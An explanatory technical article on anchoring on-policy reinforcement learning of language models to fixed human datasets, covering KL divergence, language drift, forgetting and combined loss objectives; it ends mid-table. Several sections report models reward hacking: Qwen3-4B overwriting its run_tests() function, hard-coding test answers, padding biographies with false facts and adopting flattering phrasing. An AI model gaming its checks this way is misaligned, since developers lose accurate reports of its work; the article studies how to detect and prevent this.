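# Fixed human datasets as anchors against drift during on-policy reinforcement learning

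## Why reinforcement learning moves a model away from human data

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of large language models use this method after the model has learned from a great deal of human-written text, and from then on the model learns mainly from its own outputs. The score may not favor outputs that are close to what people write, do or prefer, so the model can drift away from human data. One remedy is an anchor dataset, a fixed collection of human demonstrations, preferences or text used during reinforcement learning to limit this drift.

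### Where human data enters, and where it drops out

Suppose a company wants a model to write programs. Its engineers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web and including programs written by people. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a source file plausibly, but given a bug report, it may be as likely to write another bug report as a fix.

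Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller, chosen dataset of demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an input with the desired output, in this case a request with a good program. Either a person or another model may have written the program, and the balance has shifted toward models over the years. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models. DeepSeek-R1 began with more than 100,000 samples from an earlier reinforcement learning run of its own. A recent SFT dataset may therefore contain very little that a person wrote, so anchoring a model to it is not the same as anchoring it to human data.

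Next, the engineers use reinforcement learning. They collect programming problems with tests and give the model a reward of one point whenever its program passes. The model is now called the policy, which means a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. In each round, the policy generates several programs for a problem, a harness runs the tests, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. The training is on-policy because the optimiser uses programs generated by the current policy or a copy a few steps old.

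Lambert writes the update as the direction in which the weights must move to make the sampled output more probable, multiplied by a number for how good that output was. SFT has the same form, except that the output comes from the dataset and the number is always one. Going from SFT to reinforcement learning therefore removes the human-written program from the update. Human data still has some influence through the initial weights, the problems and the tests, but these all date from before the run. If training weakens a human habit that doesn't affect the test results, such as choosing sensible variable names, no term in the update restores it.

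The policy moves toward outputs that score well, so its direction is not random and depends largely on how outputs are scored. An on-policy update can only strengthen what the policy already produces occasionally. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to settle on high-scoring solutions near the starting model.

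### What the score leaves out

A company may want a model to write programs that solve a problem, but reward it for programs that pass the tests. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, and the proxy reward is the score used in training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective.

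*Countdown-Code* (2026) reduces this to a case where both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. The expression and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. A hack is any attempt that passes the test (a proxy reward of 1) with a wrong expression (a true reward of 0). Models also hack more ordinary programming tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of competition-style problems with deliberate loopholes, models wrote the expected answers to the test cases directly into their code.

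Hard-coding test answers can become a policy's main strategy if it earns reward more often than solving the problem does. Suppose a problem is so hard that the policy actually solves it once in a thousand attempts, but hard-codes the test answers once in fifty. Among the rewarded attempts, hard-coded answers outnumber real solutions twenty to one, and the optimiser strengthens them in about that proportion. The demonstrations in the SFT dataset may contain no hard-coding, but this update doesn't use them.

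Many tasks have no tests, so developers gather preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a judge preferred, and train a reward model to predict the judge's choice. If the judges are people, the reward reflects human judgement, but only as it was when they made their choices. Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

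Drift is any movement of the policy away from its starting behaviour. Some drift is the goal of training, as when a coding model gets genuinely better at solving problems.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, has the formula:

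D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x and weights each term by P, so the order of the two distributions matters. An example with two outcomes shows how much.

Say that the people in a dataset solve a certain problem with a loop half the time and with recursion half the time, while the policy has come to write a loop 99 times in 100. With natural logarithms:

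- D(human‖policy) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
- D(policy‖human) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The policy has nearly lost something that the data contains, and the first direction registers this much more strongly.

Now suppose people write an honest solution 99 times in 100 and hard-code the answers once, while the policy hard-codes half the time. The two values swap, so D(human‖policy) is about 0.64 and D(policy‖human) is about 1.61. D(policy‖human) is larger here because the policy often does something that people rarely do. If the 1% in either example shrinks towards zero, the larger value grows without limit, while the smaller one never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

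SFT minimises forward KL, D(data‖policy), because the SFT loss differs from it only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Developers normally use reverse KL, which puts the policy first, as a penalty during reinforcement learning. They subtract a multiple of D(policy‖reference) from the reward, where the reference is a frozen model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began.

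Training on a loss over human demonstrations helps a policy retain what people did, but only weakly discourages a new trick that no person used. A reverse KL penalty would discourage such tricks, but computing it requires the probability of the policy's own outputs under the human distribution, which a dataset of human programs doesn't provide. A model has to estimate those probabilities, and its errors then become part of the anchor.

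### Early experience with language drift

Researchers saw this problem before large language models existed. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups took small neural networks that had learned some human language, trained them to communicate for reward, and found that their language degraded.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. They trained a model to imitate these dialogues, then let it bargain for points against a copy of itself. When both copies learned, they diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one of them. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The trained model could still talk to people, but it improved mostly against the copy. Reinforcement learning raised its average score against the imitation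 model from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its average against people, with failed deals counted as zero, fell from 4.7 to 4.3.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They had one network translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. The first network's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing scored the English itself. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One trained pair used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child", and the German was still correct.

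Lee and colleagues then added a second term to the reward, the probability of the English sentence under a language model trained on human text. The English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training text. The German improved as well, so the anchor involved no trade-off in this game. However, the network began to scatter quotation marks through its sentences, because they are common in that training text. A further reward for matching the picture that each sentence described raised the English score to 26.24 at best, so fluency had been only part of what was missing.

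In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied the order in which to combine supervised updates on a fixed dataset with reward-driven play between agents. They called any such mixture supervised self-play. Starting with the dataset worked better than starting with play. In their harder game, one agent describes a photograph in English and another picks it out from nine distractors. There, training on the human captions first and then only through play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the captions. Accuracy on the human language usually dropped after each block of play and recovered after the next supervised block. The schedules that returned to the captions differed little, and Lowe and colleagues doubted that their ranking would carry over to other tasks. Still, the results are early and fairly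 direct evidence for continuing to use a fixed dataset throughout training.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could choose the right one. With reward alone, the speaker and its partner network succeeded 98% of the time, but people given the same messages did no better than chance (50%). With a captioning model trained without reinforcement learning, people chose correctly 77 or 78% of the time. Reward training on top of that captioner cut their accuracy to 62%. Adding a KL penalty raised it to 69%, and mixing in the captioning loss raised it to between 69 and 71%. Both anchors helped, but people still did worse than with the original captioner. The best speaker, at 86%, used the reward only to choose among sentences from the frozen captioner.

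Part of the explanation is that the speaker and listener learned together and could settle on a private code, which a model cannot do with a fixed test suite. When Lazaridou and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen listener, the speaker with the KL penalty reached 75%, but the one with the mixed loss stayed at 68%. They also found drift that no check of grammar or accuracy would catch. A speaker restricted to human-written captions selected one saying that Mike had a hat, which was true of both pictures, yet the listener still identified the correct picture.

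Mixing in human data also did not always prevent drift for a whole run. In the translation relay, Lu, Singhal and colleagues found that the English collapsed late in training despite a constant supervised loss on human translations (*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, 2020). Giving that loss more weight only postponed the collapse. They suspected a mismatch between the human data, which was general, and the task, which was describing images. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes an alternative that starts from a model trained on human data, then alternates between optimising for the task and imitating the optimised model's outputs.

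### Where an anchor can act

Work on large language models uses the same methods at greater scale. InstructGPT mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning updates. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations to train an adversarial part of the reward. The penalty on distance from a reference model became standard, although Lambert's lecture lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that omit it, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The table sorts these anchors by when they act during training.

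| Where the anchor acts | How human data exerts its pull | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss | The optimiser takes steps on human demonstrations or text alongside the reinforcement learning steps | Supervised self-play, in Lowe and colleagues |
| In the reward | The policy's own outputs earn more when they resemble human ones | Language-model score, in Lee and colleagues; adversarial reward, in *Right in the Right Way* |
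| In a distance penalty | The policy loses reward for outputs that a frozen reference model finds improbable; human data counts only through what that model learned from it | KL penalty, in Lazaridou and colleagues |
| In the reward model | Human preferences train the scorer, which then judges the policy's outputs | InstructGPT, as Lambert describes it |

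## Identifying and measuring the drift to be prevented

Developers use anchors against three problems: reward hacking, forgetting (the loss of abilities the model had before the current training), and outputs that become less human-like or less varied. Any of these can get worse while the others stay the same, so each needs its own measure. For example, an anchor that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests may do nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of chemistry, and vice versa.

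### A measure for each problem

The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward measures reward hacking. An evaluator scores the same outputs with both, then subtracts the average true reward from the average proxy reward. If 90% of a model's programs pass the tests used in training but only 30% pass a reliable hidden set, the gap is 60 percentage points. When every real solution passes both sets of tests, the gap equals the share of programs that hack.

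This measure is only as good as the true reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write one-paragraph biographies. The reward combined the number of checkable claims, the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supported, and a quality grade from another model, with a penalty for very simple prose. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of claims, the training reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42, but the share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model was padding its biographies with plausible but false dates, names and places. The equally weighted sum of the same scores still rose, from 0.96 to 1.46. An evaluator who took that sum as the true reward would have concluded that training had gone well, so reporting accuracy separately is safer.

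Forgetting is measurable as a drop in accuracy on older tasks that the new training leaves out. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use this formula:

drop = (1/M) · Σ [ A(π₀, Tⱼ) − A(π, Tⱼ) ]

Here A is accuracy, π₀ and π are the policies before and after training, and the sum runs over M older tasks. The researchers report the drop alongside the gain in accuracy on the new task.

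An average over familiar benchmarks can hide a severe loss. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model after SFT only on counterexamples to false theorems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a general mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its recognition of true theorems fell to zero. The paper distinguishes this loss from ordinary forgetting, partly because changing the reward repaired it without any true theorems in the training data. Whether or not the loss counts as forgetting, the older tasks must test the abilities that the new training is most likely to damage. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets for this reason.

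Human-likeness and variety are properties of many outputs together, so their measure compares distributions. An evaluator gives people and the model the same inputs and picks some features, such as length, reading level or the use of recursion. The next step is to calculate how far apart the two distributions of each feature are. One suitable distance is total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

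Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the earlier example, where people use a loop half the time and the policy does so 99% of the time, the distance is 0.49. Unlike KL divergence, it does not depend on the order of the two distributions, and it requires only feature counts.

However, different kinds of change can produce the same number. The policy that hard-codes half the time, against 1% for people, also scores 0.49. A good overall match can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose a model always uses a loop on half of the problems and recursion on the rest. Its totals match the human ones, but it never offers two approaches to the same problem. The evaluator therefore needs to take several samples for each input and make the comparison within each input.

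The choice of features also matters, because a check on length alone could miss changes in reading level or phrasing. The biographies in Wong and colleagues' experiment often reached a reading level of grade 25 to 30 or more, on a scale that estimates the years of schooling a text demands. The reward penalised prose below grade 15 but had no upper limit. In another of their environments, where the model gave medical advice, it received partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. It began to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although nothing rewarded the wording itself.

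### How much reinforcement learning forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward for several outputs to the same prompt.

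The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, so they could compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at equal accuracy on the new task. To measure forgetting of older tasks, they tested the language model on six benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left performance on these tasks nearly unchanged. When SFT matched reinforcement learning's accuracy on the new task, it forgot substantially more of the older ones, and the forgetting was worst in the mathematics experiment.

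The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence D(start‖trained), averaged over inputs from the new task. To test it on many runs, they took a small image classifier that had learned both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies could be perfect. Across about 500 runs per method, a curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

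The digit task also made it possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting policy. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from its tendency to find solutions near the starting policy, not from the algorithm as such.

A calculation shows where this tendency comes from. Let S be the set of outputs that earn the reward, and p(S) the probability that the starting policy produces one of them. Many policies always produce an output in S. The closest of these, measured by D(new‖start), keeps the starting policy's relative probabilities within S and gives all other outputs zero probability. Its distance from the starting policy is −ln p(S), which is about 1.61 for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. Reinforcing the policy's own successful samples moves it towards this closest policy,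 whereas SFT moves it towards the distribution of the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised class of policies, and note that neural networks do not generally meet the conditions.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop means accuracy on the older tasks improved.

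| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

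These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it hardly changed the balance between gain and drop, except for the Llama models on IFEval, so the researchers credit the on-policy data rather than the penalty.

SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting when the model generated all the answers before training, but little or none when it generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Anchor datasets are fixed by definition, so even one that matches the starting policy can become a poor match as training proceeds, and extra training on it may cause forgetting of its own.

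Neither study shows how much forgetting human demonstrations would cause, because both used answers generated by models. Chen and colleagues took their SFT answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while Shenfeld and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The match between the model that generates the demonstrations and the model trained on them seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. After SFT, the Qwen model did better than the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside its training.

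### Limits of KL divergence as a warning sign

*GFT* (2026), which proposes another fine-tuning method, uses KL divergence from the base model as a stand-in for forgetting. The evidence for this is mixed. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, whereas SFT on the model's own answers to MMLU questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. A KL limit that is safe for one task may therefore not be useful for another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more prior ability than SFT despite a larger KL divergence.

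KL divergence on the new task is still useful during training because measuring it requires no test data from older tasks. It can indicate when to check for forgetting, but only testing the model on the older tasks can confirm it.

On-policy reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. When Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from anything the starting policy did in a simple simulation, reinforcement learning began to erase old behaviour. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for forgetting within a single run of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, without a KL penalty. They selected problems that the model had just solved in all 16 attempts, and after one more training step its accuracy on them was about 95%.

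Liao and colleagues attribute the fall to drift on problems that no longer produce a training signal, which happens in GRPO when all the outputs in a group receive the same reward. But some of the fall would appear even if the policy had not changed. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting it right 16 times in a row, so the selected problems will include some that it does not always solve. Retesting the old policy as well as the new one on these problems would show how much of the fall comes from forgetting rather than from lucky results during selection.

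### A model that learned to overwrite its tests

Wong and colleagues' coding environment suggests that on-policy reinforcement learning needs an anchor, although the results on forgetting might suggest otherwise. Qwen3-4B receives a medium or hard programming problem and a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution. The environment does not protect this function, so if the model's program defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real tests. The prompt does not mention this loophole. A program earns 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling.

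In an early version of this environment, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before reinforcement learning. In every run, it learned to overwrite the tests within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of evaluations. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, while others printed the results without checking them or tested only the easy examples in the problem statement. The evaluation used different function names, so the model had learned more than how to write one particular name.

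In another 14% of evaluations, the model solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. These cases don't add to the gap between proxy and true reward because the solutions are correct. An evaluator should therefore count attempts to tamper with the tests as well as successful hacks. Together, these made up 93% of evaluations here.

The later version ran for 400 steps with ten random seeds, which change the order of the training data. Without a monitor to detect hacking, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems. These runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. If a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a thousand, making it certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, that divergence could reduce the reward by as little as 0.007 points, compared with 3 points for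 passing. This anchor was very weak, so its failure does not show that KL penalties fail in general.

### Why low forgetting and heavy hacking are compatible

A model can overwrite the tests by adding a few lines to its answers to coding problems. Training can make those lines more likely without changing how the model answers a chemistry question, so a benchmark of older abilities may show no loss. The forgetting experiments could easily have missed hacking too, because Shenfeld and colleagues judged success in mathematics and chemistry by the final answer alone. A model that reached the right answer by an improper route would have received full marks.

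Staying close to the starting policy does not guarantee honesty either, because the set S in the earlier calculation contains every output that earns the proxy reward, including hacks. On the hard problem discussed earlier, the starting policy finds a real solution once in a thousand attempts and hard-codes the answers once in fifty. The nearest policy that always earns the reward hard-codes the answers about 95% of the time and has a KL distance of 3.9 from the start. The nearest policy that always solves the problem honestly has a KL distance of 6.9. The tendency to stay close to the starting policy, which protects older abilities, therefore favours the hack in this case.

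Qwen3-4B, by contrast, initially solved about 20% of the training problems and almost never tried to overwrite the tests, so on a typical problem the nearest rewarded policy would have been honest. The model probably learned to hack from the problems it never solved, where overwriting the tests was the only way to earn the full reward. The same few lines of code then worked on every other problem. Wong and colleagues' results with easier problems fit this explanation. When the model could initially solve 49% of the problems, six of the ten runs hacked instead of all ten, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

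### What a fair comparison requires

A reviewer should ask for more than comparing one run with an anchor to one without. The experimental arms below distinguish the possible reasons for an improvement. They should all use the same starting model, problems and reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No anchor | How much hacking, forgetting and loss of human-likeness is there to prevent? |
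| KL penalty only | Is staying near the starting model enough? |
| Human anchor dataset | Does the proposed anchor help? |
| Model-written dataset of the same size | Does it matter that people wrote the data? |
| No anchor, loophole closed | How well can the model learn the task honestly? |

The KL-only arm is the most important comparison for judging whether human data is needed. An anchor dataset may work merely by slowing the policy's movement away from its starting point, which a KL penalty can do without new demonstrations. The penalty's coefficient needs tuning, because a value as low as 0.001 would make this arm a weak baseline. If the anchored arm also includes a KL penalty, another arm should use the same penalty without the dataset.

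The true reward must not be used in training, even indirectly by choosing the best checkpoint or the anchor's weight based on the final test. Developers can make those choices on separate problems, using the same procedure for every arm of the experiment. The human outputs used to measure human-likeness should not come from the anchor dataset, because the model could score well by memorising them.

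The arms also need to be compared at equal task performance, as measured by the true reward. Matching them on proxy reward is misleading because hacking raises it, and matching them on training time can make an anchor that only slows learning look effective. If Qwen3-4B usually finds the loophole by step 100, an anchor that doubles the time needed would appear to prevent hacking at that step. It is better to save many checkpoints, try several settings for each arm, and plot hacking, forgetting and human-likeness against true performance. Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach for forgetting. The full curves are more informative than any single matched point when a run that hacks never reaches the true performance of an anchored run, which may happen.

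Finally, hacking has to be common enough without an anchor for a test to show whether the anchor prevents it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* first tried to produce hacking directly through reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen3 8B and 14B, and failed, so any anchor would have appeared to work in that setup. Even in an environment that does produce hacking, one run is not enough. With Wong and colleagues' easier problems, hacking never appeared in four of the ten runs without a monitor. At that rate, a useless anchor would appear to work in a single run 40% of the time, and in all of three runs about 6% of the time.

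## Adding a supervised loss on human demonstrations

The most direct way to use an anchor dataset is to continue supervised fine-tuning on it while reinforcement learning runs. Each update then pushes the policy towards both high-scoring outputs and the human demonstrations.

### The combined objective

The policy π maximises the sum of two terms:

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] + w · E[ log π(y′|x′) ]

In the first term, x is a training problem, y is an output the policy produced for it, and R is the reward. In the second term, x′ is an input from the anchor dataset and y′ is its human demonstration. The weight w sets how much log-likelihood counts relative to reward.

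For the coding model, one training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several programs for each problem in a batch.
2. The harness runs the tests. The algorithm gives each program an advantage A, which in the simplest case is its reward minus the average reward for that problem.
3. The trainer draws a batch of demonstrations from the dataset and calculates how probable the current policy finds each one. This requires no new samples and no tests.
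4. The optimiser adds the two gradients and changes the weights once:

g = Σ A · ∇ log π(y|x) + w · Σ ∇ log π(y′|x′)

A can be negative, but w is always positive, so the second sum never directly lowers the probability of a hack. It raises the probability of the demonstrated program, and the hack becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

Raising the second term lowers the forward KL divergence, D(data‖policy), as in ordinary SFT. For one input, let h(y) be the share of its demonstrations that consist of output y. Then

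Σ h(y) log π(y) = −H(h) − D(h‖π)

where H(h) is the fixed entropy of the demonstrations. Many datasets have only one demonstration per input. In that case h puts all its probability on a single program, and this term on its own would train the policy to reproduce that program every time. The policy can then learn the variety in how people solve a problem only by generalising from one input to another.

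The second sum also covers only the inputs in the dataset. If the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each input, the demonstrations would change only the entries for their own inputs. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so the effect spreads to other inputs, but the objective doesn't determine how far.

### How much weight it takes to stop a hack

Let the policy choose between an honest solution and a hack, with probability p of hacking. The hack earns D more reward on average, and the demonstrations are always honest. Leaving out constants, the combined objective is

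pD + w · ln(1 − p)

Its slope in p is D − w/(1 − p), which is zero at

p = 1 − w/D

When w is at least D, the slope is never positive, so the best choice is p = 0. If D = 0.5, training settles at 80% hacking with a weight of 0.1, 50% with a weight of 0.25, and none with a weight of 0.5, however long it runs.

D is the hack's reward minus the average reward of an honest attempt, so it varies by problem. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, passing the tests earned 3 points. D is therefore 3 on a problem the model never solves honestly, and removing the hack there takes a weight of 3. D is zero on a problem the model always solves honestly, and any positive weight is enough. A single weight for the whole run has to be large enough for the hardest problems, which makes it much larger than the easy ones need.

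Standard GRPO gives a different answer because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. That standard deviation is proportional to D, so D cancels out. In large groups, the reward then pushes the log-odds of hacking up by √(p(1 − p)), while the demonstrations push them down by wp. The two balance at p = 1/(1 + w²), which is 99% for w = 0.1, 80% for w = 0.5 and 10% for w = 3. So a weight that works with one algorithm may fail with another on the same problems.

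On an input without demonstrations, the second term disappears and only pD is left, so a policy that cannot generalise hacks every time, whatever the weight on the supervised loss. A policy with a single value of p for all inputs would hack no more often on the new input than on the demonstrated ones. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far supervised training under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small models to show one of four behaviours, such as reward hacking or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 prompts, producing 120 trained models. Some behaviours appeared under almost every other prompt, while others stayed with the training prompt. Behaviours tended to spread more widely when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was close to that of its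 default prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72. This is a reason to present demonstrations under the default prompt. However, the trained behaviours were mostly quirks and faults, and honest work may spread differently.

### Demonstrations in robotics

Robotics researchers used the combined objective well before it reached large language models. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, called their version demonstration-augmented policy gradient. They trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a door and turn a pen to a given angle. Each task had 25 demonstrations. For the first three tasks, these came from people wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset. The pen was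 hard to handle without a sense of touch, so its demonstrations came from a policy already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

Training began with behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the demonstrations. Every reinforcement learning update after that included the log-likelihood term. The hammer task shows why the demonstrations were still worth using at this stage. After behaviour cloning, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations also showed how to hit the nail, but this became useful only once reinforcement learning had made the grasp reliable.

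With demonstrations, the hand learned to move the ball with 90% success in 52 iterations. Reinforcement learning from scratch needed 880, even with a reward carefully designed to guide it. When the hand had no demonstrations and was rewarded only for completing the task, it never learned to move the ball, hammer the nail or open the door. The policies trained with demonstrations also coped better with objects of a different size or mass, and their movements looked more human. Without demonstrations, the hand held the hammer oddly and bent its wrist unnaturally to unlatch the door.

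This is weak evidence that human demonstrations can preserve human-likeness during on-policy reinforcement learning, and there is little other evidence. The researchers judged the movements by eye. The policies without demonstrations also learned from a different reward and had no behaviour cloning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added loss.

The weight on the demonstrations was proportional to 0.1 × 0.95^k times the largest advantage in the current batch, where k is the iteration number. By iteration 52, the decaying factor had fallen to 7% of its starting value. Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted the weight to fade because a policy that performs as well as its demonstrators has nothing more to learn from them. That makes sense if the reward is right, but if the policy is moving toward a reward hack, the weight fades when it matters most. In the example above, with D =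 0.5, a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 5% per iteration allows 80% hacking after about 32 iterations.

*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied the method to physical robots, describes the added term as keeping the policy close to the experts' actions in states that the experts visited. A pilot study in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) trained a policy to move objects within a 0.3-metre-wide part of a table. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time in that area, but only 69% of the time over the full 0.5 metres. Both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning were restricted to the narrower area, so the drop shows a limit of the whole training procedure, not of the demonstrations alone.

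### The language-model hybrids

Language-model researchers returned to the idea in 2025, mostly to help models solve harder mathematics problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, and a demonstration supplies a correct solution to learn from. Most of these demonstrations came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the results tell us more about imitation in general than about human data.

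Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced LUFFY, which puts one demonstration into each group with seven of the policy's own attempts. The demonstration's advantage determines how strongly the policy imitates it. If all seven attempts fail, the group's average reward is 1/8 and the demonstration's advantage is 7/8. If six succeed, its advantage is 1/8, and if all seven succeed, it is zero.

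The method also weights the update towards each demonstrated token by a function of the policy's current probability for that token. The basic version uses the probability itself, so a token with a probability of 1% gets one-fiftieth of the weight of a token with a probability of 50%. With this weighting, the policy soon ignored the unfamiliar steps in the demonstrations. LUFFY therefore uses a flatter function, which raises that ratio to about three-fifths.

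*RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), proposed a few months later, goes further by giving extra weight to correct steps to which the policy assigns low probability. The probability of a step under the demonstrator is usually unknown, so the method estimates it as a mixture of the policy's own recent probability and a uniform distribution. Including the recent policy stops the weights from growing out of control when the demonstrator and the policy differ greatly.

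*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses each demonstration twice, once in a group, as in LUFFY, and once in an ordinary SFT loss. The SFT loss has a weight of 0.5 · exp(−H), where H is the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain its choices are. The weight is 0.5 for a completely certain policy and 0.18 when H is 1. Fixing the weight at 1 lowered the average score from 59.1 to 55.1. But the formula never gives a weight above 0.5, so the drop may come from the larger weight rather than from no longer adjusting it to entropy.

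Another approach uses the demonstrations only when the policy fails. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this error-aware routing and uses it to train agents that operate Android apps. The agent attempts an instruction several times, and if no attempt earns full reward, the trainer adds a supervised step on the correct actions. These actions come from AndroidControl, a dataset recorded by human annotators, so *CGL* is one of the few language-model hybrids that learn from human demonstrations.

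The table gives each method's main result and its developers' measurements of drift. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, or five for SRFT.

| Work | Source of demonstrations | Main result, against reinforcement learning without demonstrations | Evidence about drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | People, except for the pen task | 52 iterations to learn to move a ball, against 880 | Human-likeness, judged by eye |
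| Yan and colleagues (LUFFY) | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.1 in mathematics, against 45.5 | Entropy |
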